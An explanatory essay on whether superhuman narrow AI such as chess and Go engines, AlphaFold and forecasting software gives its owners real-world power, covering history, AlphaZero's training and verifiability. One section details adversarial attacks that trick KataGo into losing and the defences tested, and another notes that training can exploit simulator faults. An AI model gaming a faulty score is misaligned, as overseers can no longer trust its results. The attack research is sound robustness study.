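# Has superhuman narrow AI turned skill in one domain into real-world power?

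## What would it mean for a narrow AI to give someone power?

Narrow artificial intelligence (narrow AI) is software that does one kind of task and cannot transfer its skill to others. Examples include programs that play chess, predict the shapes of proteins, trade shares, forecast the weather or choose which advertisements appear beside a web page. Machines passed the best people at some of these tasks long ago. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by 2018 programs from the company DeepMind had overtaken people at the board game Go and at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Such skill has obvious market value in some fields and almost none in others. Whether it has brought anyone money, influence or military strength, and for how long, differs from case to case, and comparing the cases requires definitions that people who argue about AI often leave vague.

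### Narrow, general and superhuman

Narrow AI differs from general AI in breadth. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could not transfer its skill even to similar games. Its successor AlphaZero plays chess, shogi and Go, yet *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) still classes it as narrow, because its strength came from playing millions of games against itself, not from applying what it knew about one game to another. A narrow AI also need not be highly capable. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) puts the voice assistants Siri and Alexa in the same category as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.

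A general AI agent combines two properties, generality and agency. *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on "levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen standard of performance. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and a system that looks general by a low standard can look narrow by a high one. Agency is the capacity to choose and carry out one's own steps towards a goal. AlphaFold has practically none. It takes in a protein's amino acid sequence, returns a structure and stops. A chess engine has a little, since it picks moves in order to win, but its goal does not extend beyond the game.

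An AI can be skilled without acting autonomously. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability, on a scale from a tool under full human control to a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher settings possible, but designers and users still choose the setting. The paper adds that the risks of narrow systems, at every level of capability, probably come more from what people do than from the systems themselves. By the same reasoning, any power a narrow system yields belongs to a person or an organisation, because the system has no purposes of its own beyond its task.

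"Superhuman" is the least clear of these words, because writers use it for three different achievements. The simplest is beating the best person head to head. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which are calculated from past results so that the gap between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* gives the engine Stockfish a rating of 3545 and Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, 2839. By the standard formula, Carlsen could expect about 2% of the points, though this figure is rough because engines and people mostly play in separate pools. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that Stockfish would crush any human player even though it does not understand the game better than all humans in all situations.

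A program can also match experts while working far faster or more cheaply. Even translation software that is worse than a professional can translate a million pages overnight. Strictly speaking, this is not superhuman skill, since a large enough team could do the same work. But there is a good deal of money in cheap, adequate work, and with enough speed a program can do useful work that no group of people could do at all. For example, no workforce could choose a sensible advertisement for every reader of every page while the page loads, though an editor could choose one for a single reader.

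The usual reference point for strict senses of "superhuman" is the "superhuman narrow" class in Morris and colleagues. Their table sorts narrow and general systems into six levels of performance, and systems at the top level outperform every human. The narrow systems at that level include AlphaFold, AlphaZero and Stockfish. Deep Blue and AlphaGo are one level down, among systems at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, although both are famous for beating champions. The paper describes its placements as approximate, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts Deep Blue as superhuman. The September 2025 revision of the table still listed no general system at the top level. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also separates narrow from general ability. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as requiring superhuman ability across virtually all domains of human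 activity, which excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold, even though today's general models already exceed people in many respects. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* reports that the philosopher Susan Schneider calls such lopsided systems "savant" AI.

Morris and colleagues rate systems in the DeepMind table by what they could do, not by how people use them, because legal, social and ethical obstacles can keep a capable system from being deployed. A program could reach the top level without ever being used outside the laboratory.

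### Capability and power

Power is the ability to change one's surroundings or other people's behaviour, including through money, law or force. The Post Carbon Institute separates physical power, the ability to do something, from social power, the ability to get other people to do something. A forecast that saves a harvest adds to the farmer's physical power. Software that selects what millions of people read can give its owner social power.

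Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this distinction central to their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that the word "intelligence" conflates capability (roughly, how well a system performs) with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. The technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the essay, quotes their complaint that relying on such "slippery concepts" has clouded reasoning about advanced AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes a similar point in *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, joking that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin's power depended heavily on the state he controlled.

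Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long causal chain between capability and power. Somebody invents a method, somebody builds a product on it, early users learn to work with it, and organisations and laws adapt. Each step moves at its own pace. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, illustrates the early part with law: a better language model is an invention, a research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion, the spread of a technology to users and rivals. Narayanan notes in slides for a World Bank conference that an AI can pass the bar exam, but that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that many limits on what AI can bring about lie outside the software, so no improvement in its design removes them. Such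 limits can be as stubborn as those in air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that generality alone is not enough for a technology to change society. The technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and give rise to complementary inventions.

This account fits a hospital or a law firm better than it fits a stock exchange. A trading program's output is already an order to buy or sell, and an advertising system's output is already on the reader's screen. Very few steps separate skill from effect in both cases, which weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow change. Their critics tend to accept that such steps exist but dispute how much they slow AI's effects. *ai is not normal technology*, for instance, grants that diffusion is slow where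 safety is critical but still says that AI may transform what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

### What people conclude from the chess engines

Both sides of a wider dispute about how much power AI could gain appeal to narrow systems. One side finds them reassuring because machines have been far better than us at chess for decades, and more recently at predicting protein structures, without gaining any wider power, so they think intelligence must give less power than people fear. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats chess programs as a preview of superintelligence and concludes that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". The other side replies that such machines could not have gained wider power however skilled they were, because a chess engine has neither the means nor a reason to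 do anything except play chess. On this view, the record of narrow AI reveals little about a general AI agent, which might have both. How far either inference holds depends partly on what happened in the individual cases.

### Five questions to put to each case

How much power a narrow AI gives someone depends partly on its domain. Perfect play at chess is worth some prize money and a good deal of prestige, but a small improvement in choosing advertisements is worth far more because so many sales depend on it. It also matters how far a machine can surpass human skill. Narayanan and Kapoor expect relatively few real tasks to resemble chess, where sheer computation lets a machine far outperform people. Still, a machine that is only slightly better than experts in a valuable domain may be worth more than one that is vastly better in a less valuable one.

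How much power a narrow AI gives someone also depends on whether its output leads straight to action or waits on slower steps. The slowest or scarcest step in a process, its bottleneck, limits the gain from speeding up all the others. If a new medicine took ten years to reach patients and software eliminated the first two, patients would still wait eight years.

A technology can do enormous good without making its owner more powerful, because most of the benefit can easily go to customers, suppliers or the public. Economists call the share that the owner keeps "value capture."

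The owner of a system keeps the lead only until the system spreads to rivals. A system also becomes more valuable as more people use it, and publishing the method helps it spread to both users and rivals.

The last question is who decides how the system is used. It may be the owner, or it may be a customer, a regulator or a commanding officer. If users overrule a superhuman system, it has much less effect than its test scores suggest. An essay on the blog Windows on Theory lists protein-folding software and code-completion engines among the tools that humans can and will use in any contest with AI. That seems right for narrow systems, but the essay doesn't specify which humans would use them.

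### An invented example: the supermarket's forecast

Suppose a supermarket chain sells $2 billion of fresh food a year. Ordering the wrong amounts costs it $100 million a year, partly in food it throws away and partly in sales it loses to empty shelves. It then adopts a program that predicts each shop's demand better than any human buyer and halves the forecasting error.

Of the $100 million in yearly waste, $40 million comes from fixed delivery days and pack sizes, which a better forecast wouldn't change. Even a perfect forecast would therefore save only $60 million a year. Halving the forecast error would save $30 million rather than $50 million, assuming that the cost falls in proportion to the error.

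Each year, the chain pays $6 million of its $30 million saving to the company that wrote the software. In the first year, it spends half of the remaining $24 million on lower prices to win customers from its rivals and keeps the other $12 million. But the rivals can buy the same program. They catch up in equal steps, and as they cut their own prices, the chain has to pass on more of its saving to customers. It keeps $8 million in the second year, $4 million in the third and nothing after that.

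| Who gains, in millions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Each year from 4 to 10 | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chain | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 24 |
| Its shoppers | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 216 |
| The software company | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 300 |

So a superhuman forecaster creates $300 million of value over ten years, and the chain that uses it keeps 8%, or $24 million. The software company gets two and a half times as much, before counting what rival chains pay it. The chain's share is about 0.1% of its fresh-food sales over the same period, which benefits its shareholders but gives it no power over anyone.

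Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter. If the forecast relied on customer records that no rival could obtain, rivals would never catch up, and the chain would keep $12 million every year. Its ten-year gain would be $120 million instead of $24 million, even though the program would be no more accurate. If shop managers distrusted the program and overrode half of its orders, the total saving would fall to $15 million a year. The licence would still cost $6 million, and the chain's own ten-year gain, with rivals catching up as before, would drop from $24 million to $9 million.

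Finally, suppose the chain is the only large buyer for the vegetable growers in its region. With its forecast, the chain knows a month ahead when their crops will be in surplus, and it holds back orders until they accept a lower price. Here the forecast does help the chain change other people's behaviour, which is power in the full sense. But most of that power comes from being the only large buyer, and the chain would have had a good part of it even with a mediocre forecast.

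## Did experts expect that mastering chess or Go would require general intelligence?

In the first decades of AI research, some of the field's leading figures expected that a machine able to beat the best chess players would need general intelligence, or something close to it.

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the earliest chess programs, argued that anyone who built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The sociologist Anicker (2025), in *When machines take over*, traces such hopes partly to the game's prestige and partly to its convenience, since its rules are easy to program but no computer can calculate every line to the end. People play chess with foresight and judgement that they also use in the rest of life, and those who held these hopes assumed that a machine could play as well only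 if it had the same abilities.

In a 1957 talk, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that the chess program Simon had written with Newell and Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960.

In his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat any player at chess would be a program "of general intelligence". It would be as temperamental as a person, and might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He warned that he might change his mind. The computer scientist Ernest Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the idea seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he adds a caution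 about hindsight.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", made a weaker claim when he called chess the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of AI. McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, credits the phrase to the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who may have used it to placate physicists who resented the computer time he spent on a chess match. Geneticists study fruit flies because they are cheap and produce a new generation in two weeks. Chess would similarly give AI researchers a small, convenient way to study how thinking works, which does not imply that a program must think to win at chess.

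### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

Dreyfus was the best-known early dissenter. In game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, he saw dramatic early success on easy cases followed by a stall. Two AI researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", and Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. This error later became known as the "first step fallacy", the belief that an early success shows that the last step will succeed too. Dreyfus's *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) credits the term to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

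Dreyfus had a more specific argument about chess. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a human player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus thought that people manage with so few because a vague awareness of the whole board draws their attention to the part that matters, and they start to calculate only there. He argued that a digital computer has no such awareness, so its programmers must define in advance what counts as, for example, danger to a piece. But danger depends on who is ahead, who is attacking and what the next exchange would uncover, and these things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. The programmers must either settle for crude definitions, which make the program play crudely, or refine them until the program runs in a circle. Dreyfus therefore counted chess and Go among the games that need "global intuition", and he thought that beyond a certain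 point the limits of chess programs that relied on rules of thumb would be "a matter of principle".

This holds up well as a description of human play, but it failed as a forecast about machines, because a crude definition of danger does little harm if the program looks far enough ahead to see that the piece will be captured. Dreyfus had some evidence of this. He noted in 1965 that, wherever anyone had compared them, programs without clever rules of thumb had done as well as programs that had them, or better. This didn't make him more optimistic about chess programs, presumably because the number of positions grows so fast with each move. Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, recalls that the program Mac Hack became notorious for beating Dreyfus.

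Readers still disagree about how much credit Dreyfus deserves. In the comments on *AI prediction case study 2*, a LessWrong post about his 1965 paper, one reader calls him a "baseline predictor" who gives the same pessimistic answer every time, so nobody can learn much when he is right. But Dreyfus also gave reasons, and in them he distinguished chess from the rest of thought better than his opponents did. He also foresaw that a person who could hand the calculation to a machine would be a formidable player.

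### How Deep Blue won

IBM's Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996. In May 1997 a stronger version won the six-game rematch 3½–2½.

A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) considers a program that looks seven moves ahead for each side. That gives 35 to the power of 14 possible lines, more than a billion trillion. The program can skip most of them, because once it finds one reply that refutes a move, it need not examine the others. At best, this reduces the total to about its square root, 35 to the power of 7, or some 64 billion. The newspaper put the number at 50 or 60 billion. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a search of that size would take it four or five minutes.

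At the end of each line, the program estimates which side stands better using an evaluation function, a formula that programmers and chess masters wrote by hand. A pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, with adjustments for where each piece stands and how well it protects the king. The program then works backwards through the lines, assuming each player picks the best move available, and plays the move with the best guaranteed result.

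Deep Blue's skill at chess did not carry over to anything else. Davis pointed out that it could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, or what checkmate is. It could only "generate a next move of extraordinary quality". Writing after the 1996 match, Davis thought that Hofstadter's prediction had failed but that his larger point had survived. Kasparov won that match by working out where the machine was weak and steering towards it, which Deep Blue could not do to him. A year later, this was no longer enough to win. Anicker concludes more bluntly that people are so bad at calculating chess positions that a computer with very little understanding of the game can beat them.

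Kasparov accused IBM of letting a human player help Deep Blue during their 1997 match, though he never proved it. His suspicion rested on the old assumption that certain moves need a human mind.

Many AI researchers had dropped that assumption by then. The abstract for a 1991 conference panel, *The Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence Research*, already described the field as undervaluing chess, in part because brute force worked. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a review of a book on computer chess, McCarthy criticized the programmers by comparing their work to genetics if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies to race. In that case, he wrote, "we would have very fast fruit flies", and only a little science. He estimated that Deep Blue used many millions of times as much computing as a human playing at the same level, and he took this as a measure of how little anyone understood about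 intelligence.

### Go takes the place of chess

Two months after Kasparov's defeat, The New York Times presented Go as the new test. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. They have about 200 possible moves a turn, so a search as deep as the one above would take a computer as fast as Deep Blue a year and a half for each move. The program would also be unable to evaluate the positions it reached, because no piece has a fixed value and a single stone can turn a player's largest structure into the opponent's. "Brute-force searching is completely and utterly worthless for Go," said David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest programs.

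People now drew the same conclusion about Go that they had once drawn about chess. The newspaper's article presented a future win over a human Go champion as a sign that artificial intelligence was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, said that such a win might take a hundred years, "maybe even longer", and that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months. Writers often quote Hut as an example of expert error, although he was not an AI researcher and hedged his guess.

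Go programs then improved in a way few had expected. Programmers let the machine finish the game many times with partly random moves and count how often each side won, instead of writing an evaluation function. One such program, Fuego, beat the top professional Chou Chun-hsun in 2009 on a small 9-by-9 board. Its makers wrote in *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (IEEE Spectrum, 2014) that they had given it only the basic rules. Another, Crazy Stone, beat the former Japanese champion Yoshio Ishida on the full board in 2013, with a head start of four stones. In 2014 the strong amateur Franz-Jozef Dickhut played Crazy Stone on equal terms, lost the first game by a point and a half, and won the match. Crazy Stone's author, Rémi Coulom, guessed that year that a program might need ten more years to beat a top professional without a head start, but said he did not like making predictions.

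In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, by five games to none. In March 2016 in Seoul it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Like earlier programs, AlphaGo sampled possible games, but it added neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to suggest promising moves and estimate who was winning. The networks learned from records of human games and then from games that AlphaGo played against itself. Lee said afterwards that the match "clearly showed my weaknesses, but not the weakness of humanity", according to a report in the Deccan Herald.

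### Wrong about what the task needed

Newell, Shaw and Simon thought that building a chess machine would mean finding the core of thought. Dreyfus thought that computer chess would stall because computers lack something essential to human thought. Both predictions wrongly assumed that the human way of playing chess was the only way, and Deep Blue refuted them by succeeding at chess without the quality Dreyfus thought computers lacked.

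Experts were half right about Go. Fotland said that a Go program would have to play "smart like a person", and in 2002 he still expected a strong one to teach more about making computers think like people than chess had, according to The Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002). AlphaGo did need something like a master's judgement of a position, which its networks supplied, but it didn't need the other traits that accompany that judgement in a human, such as language, common sense or a desire to win prizes. In a 1997 review, McCarthy also called it "absolutely necessary" for a Go program to divide the board into parts and analyse them somewhat separately. AlphaGo had no explicit procedure for this, though its networks may have learned something equivalent.

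Dreyfus was wrong to apply the first-step fallacy to chess, because programmers kept improving their programs until Deep Blue beat the world champion. The fallacy applies much better to the inference from chess to general intelligence, since Deep Blue's victory brought nobody much closer to a machine that could talk about poetry.

### Wrong about when it would fall

Errors about dates are a separate issue, because someone can be right about what a task requires and still misjudge how long it will take. Also, some forecasts were too early and others too late.

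| Forecast | Game | Expected date | Actual date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | Chess | By 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| McCarthy, 1989 | Chess | Perhaps 1992 | 1997 | 5 years too early |
| Hut, 1997 | Go | Perhaps 2097 or later | 2016 | About 80 years too late |
| Coulom, 2014 | Go | Perhaps 2024 | 2016 | About 8 years too late |

Four forecasts are too few to show what experts in general expected, but Elon Musk also remarked in 2016 that many experts had thought a win at Go was ten years away. McCarthy came close on chess because by 1989 the method was settled and mostly needed faster computers, so he could extrapolate from past progress. In the same talk, he judged the best chess programs to be only three levels behind the world champion and Go programs twenty, and he said that Go would need a totally different kind of research. It did, which made the date hard to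 predict even for Coulom, who knew the existing methods as well as anyone, because AlphaGo's strength came from adding a new one.

### Hofstadter changes his mind, more than once

Hofstadter gave up his chess prediction quickly. In 1996 he told a reporter that he had once believed chess required thought but now saw that it did not, just as flying does not require flapping wings. He kept his view of the mind by changing his view of chess. By 2013 he had lost interest in the result. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he asked in a profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. He said the program revealed nothing about how Kasparov sees a board.

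Hofstadter found language models harder to dismiss. In 2022 he was still mocking GPT-3, an early large language model, for its confident answers to nonsense questions. A year later he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had answered "so what?" to Deep Blue, but now he listed chess, Go and translation among the goals he had thought far off and had since seen machines reach. He feared that machines might soon leave human intelligence far behind. He did not retract everything, and that same summer he published a complaint that an essay GPT-4 had written in his name sounded nothing like him.

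### The same mistake with today's exams

A high score on *Humanity's Last Exam* would not on its own show general intelligence or the ability to do research independently, its organisers warn. The exam, described in a paper published in *Nature* in January 2026, has 2,500 difficult questions from across the academic disciplines. The organisers collected questions from specialists and discarded those that the leading AI models of the time could answer. No single person could score well on all of it, so someone reasoning as Newell, Shaw and Simon did might conclude that a system with a high score must have the all-round understanding that a person would need.

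The comparison with Deep Blue is limited because the language models that take this exam can also write software and translate novels. The evidence of their breadth comes from those other tasks, not from the exam. Anyone could have shown that Deep Blue was narrow by asking it a question about chess, which it could not have answered. Checking a language model's breadth requires trying it on work that nobody chose in advance as a test, which takes longer and gives a less clear answer.

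People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss what an AI achieves because they think it lacks true intelligence. An essay excerpted on the wiki page *Douglas Hofstadter* describes recent decades as one surprise after another at how much AI can do without being "generally intelligent". It then describes imaginary alien archaeologists who study an AI with a career like Alexander's or Caesar's and conclude that it only matched patterns in its training data and never showed true intelligence.

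## Why did superhuman AI come first in closed domains that can be simulated?

AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules, practised only against itself, and in chess overtook the best existing program within hours. Its training method explains much about which tasks machines mastered early, because it depends on features of board games that most real-world tasks lack.

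### How AlphaZero trains

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search. The network takes a board position, s, and returns p, a list of probabilities that show how promising each possible move looks before any search. It also returns v, a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) write this as (p, v) = f_θ(s), where f_θ is the network and θ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The parameters start out random, so at first p and v are useless.

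The search improves on the network's first guess, p. It follows possible continuations from the current position one at a time, preferring moves that the network rates as probable, that the search has rarely tried, and that led to good positions when tried. When a continuation reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the estimate goes into the average for every move on the way there. During training, AlphaZero follows 800 continuations before each move. The share of them that passed through each available move gives a second list of probabilities, π, which is usually a better guide than p because p is made without looking ahead.

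AlphaZero chooses moves for both sides in this way, with some randomness so that it also tries moves other than its favourite. At the end of the game, the rules supply the result, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every position in the game then becomes a training example, with its own π and z. Training changes θ in many small steps to reduce a quantity called the loss, l:

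l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result and the predicted one. The second measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. It is the sum of each entry in π times the logarithm of the matching entry in p, with the sign reversed. (The raised T is notation for multiplying two lists this way.) In the last term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the parameters and c is a small constant. This term penalises large parameters, which discourages the network from fitting the quirks of particular games.

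Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and estimates v at 0.1, an almost even game. The search tries them 200, 560 and 40 times, so π is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. If the player goes on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81, and the second is about 1.10. If the network's probabilities had matched π, the second term would have been about 0.75, its minimum for this π. Training therefore raises v and the probability of the second move.

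A better network then improves the next search, which gives the network a better training target. The network probably learns to judge positions near the end of the game reliably first, then the positions that lead to them, and eventually the opening. This is because the search can reach a checkmate two moves away, and the rules give its exact value.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the 2018 *Science* version of the work, reports that 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips generated the games and 16 second-generation chips trained the network.

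| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Time to overtake an earlier champion program | Final match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | Won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 2 hours (Elmo) | Won 91.2% against Elmo |
| Go | 140 million | 13 days | 30 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) | Won 61% against AlphaGo Zero |

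The Go figures are less certain than the others. The 2017 paper gave 21 million games in 34 hours. *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018* (Yamashita, 2019), a post to a mailing list for Go programmers, pointed out the change and asked whether it was a typo. The text of the *Science* paper also gives 13 days.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, because its network directed the search to the most promising moves. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, notes that the network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

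### What a board game provides

AlphaZero's programmers had to know the rules exactly, because the program uses them during its search to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score it. A lost game does no damage, and the next one can start almost immediately. The score is exact, so nobody can dispute the result. Practice is also practically unlimited. AlphaZero played about 1,360 chess games a second in training, and a person playing ten a day would need about 12,000 years to match its total. This took a lot of computing. On a single chip, the chess games would have taken about five years and the Go games about 178.

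Researchers have since relaxed some of these conditions. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes MuZero, a later DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari video games without being given the rules. It still practised by playing and needed a score.

In chess and Go, both players can also see everything, while negotiators and doctors usually can't. Hidden information is less of an obstacle than it might seem. By 2018, when the computer scientist Noam Brown complained that AI researchers were neglecting it, he had already helped build a program that beat top professionals at poker, where players can't see each other's cards.

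### Learning from archives and from users

A large archive of solved cases can take the place of practice. Nobody can simulate exactly how a protein folds with a practical amount of computing, but laboratories have been depositing the structures they measure in a public database since 1971, and DeepMind trained AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 of them. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference between the structure it predicts from a protein's sequence and the measured one. AI weather models learn in much the same way from decades of reconstructed past weather, by predicting the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead. Both archives record what happened in nature rather than what experts predicted, so a network trained on them can become better than the experts. An archive of doctors' diagnoses would mostly teach a network to diagnose as doctors do, including their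 mistakes. The main drawback is that an archive is finite, and laboratories needed about half a century to fill the protein database.

Software that chooses advertisements or videos can learn from its users while it works. It estimates how likely a person is to click on each candidate, shows one, and within seconds has a new training example. Its owner can also show two versions of the software to two random groups of people and keep whichever does better. The software needs no simulator because it practises on the audience it will serve, and the result of a bad guess is little worse than an ignored advertisement. Its weakness is that it is scored on clicks, which accurately record what people did but are a poor measure of whether they were glad they did it.

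### When a condition fails

Outside games, simulators are only approximate, and training in one can teach a system things that are false in the real world. Mind Matters' *Why AI Chess Champs Are Not Taking Over the World* quotes a 2018 Quanta Magazine article about robot arms. Simulations teach an arm basic physics but miss the details of touching surfaces, so the arm needs real experience to screw the cap on a bottle. The same article mentions self-driving cars, which might meet something no one thought to simulate, such as a bird flying straight at the camera. Mind Matters is an advocacy outlet that stresses the limits of AI, and its examples are old. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, though their makers needed millions of miles on real roads as well as simulation.

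Small errors in a simulator also accumulate. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a 100-step plan has a 37% chance of meeting no errors. Practice can make this worse, because a move that exploits a fault in the simulator scores as highly as a sound one, and an AI is likely to find such moves over millions of attempts. Engineers can reduce the gap between simulation and reality by randomly varying the simulator's settings or by finishing the training in the real world, which is slower and puts equipment at risk. Simulated dogfights have the same problem.

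Unclear goals cause a different problem, since practice doesn't improve a system if nobody can tell which attempts were good. Mind Matters contrasts the success of IBM's Watson on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with its failure in medicine, where some questions have no correct answer. One example is how to tell a patient that more treatment may make life worse without making it longer. Some medical questions are like this, but many do have right answers, and Watson could have failed on those too.

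AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess. If each game had taken a day to produce a result, and DeepMind could have run 1,000 at a time, the training would have lasted 120 years. A company testing business strategies would wait much longer than a day for each result, and by then the market would have changed.

### A superhuman program that amateurs can beat

Even in a closed domain, a program learns only from the positions that come up in training. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, trains mostly by self-play, as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could see the output of KataGo's network for any position but not the network's parameters.

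An early attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked that method and trained a new attacker, which learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of a typical game, often until one move before the capture.

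The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting far above human strength. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on good consumer hardware.

The attacker still loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to win.

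KataGo's developers then started a small fraction of its practice games from positions with such rings. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of its games against the improved version. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two other defences. One alternated nine times between training a new attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other rebuilt the program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the original design caused the weakness.

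| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| None (2022), with far more search | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2023) | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

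The figures for 2022 and May 2023 come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest from Tseng and colleagues. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the attackers and the amount of search differ. The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of its games against the program hardened over nine rounds won only 4% when that program searched 4,096 positions per move. A separate attacker, trained for longer, still won 42% when the program searched 65,536.

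The vision transformer's failure suggests that the network's design is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays opponents like itself may never see a strategy it would not choose. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The result matters most where someone has a reason to look for weaknesses, such as in trading and war. An owner can make such attacks harder by keeping the system private, but the expert's wins show that an attacker can learn a trick on one program and use it on another without access to its workings.

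### Does ease of checking predict what AI masters?

*Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, notes that some tasks, such as sudoku puzzles, are much easier to check than to do. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a Chinese blog post about the law, lists Wei's five conditions for easy checking: there is an objective right answer, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result reflects quality with little noise, and answers get finely graded scores instead of just a pass or fail.

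Board games meet the first four conditions but not the last, since a game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. AlphaZero's method makes up for this. AlphaZero always plays an opponent about as strong as itself, so results stay informative, and π gives it a detailed target for every move.

Code and mathematics fit the law well, and by 2026 general models are strongest in these two fields. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* points out that a coding task can come with its own tests, and that competition problems in mathematics come with known answers. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing tests or answers in advance, and some programs can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language.

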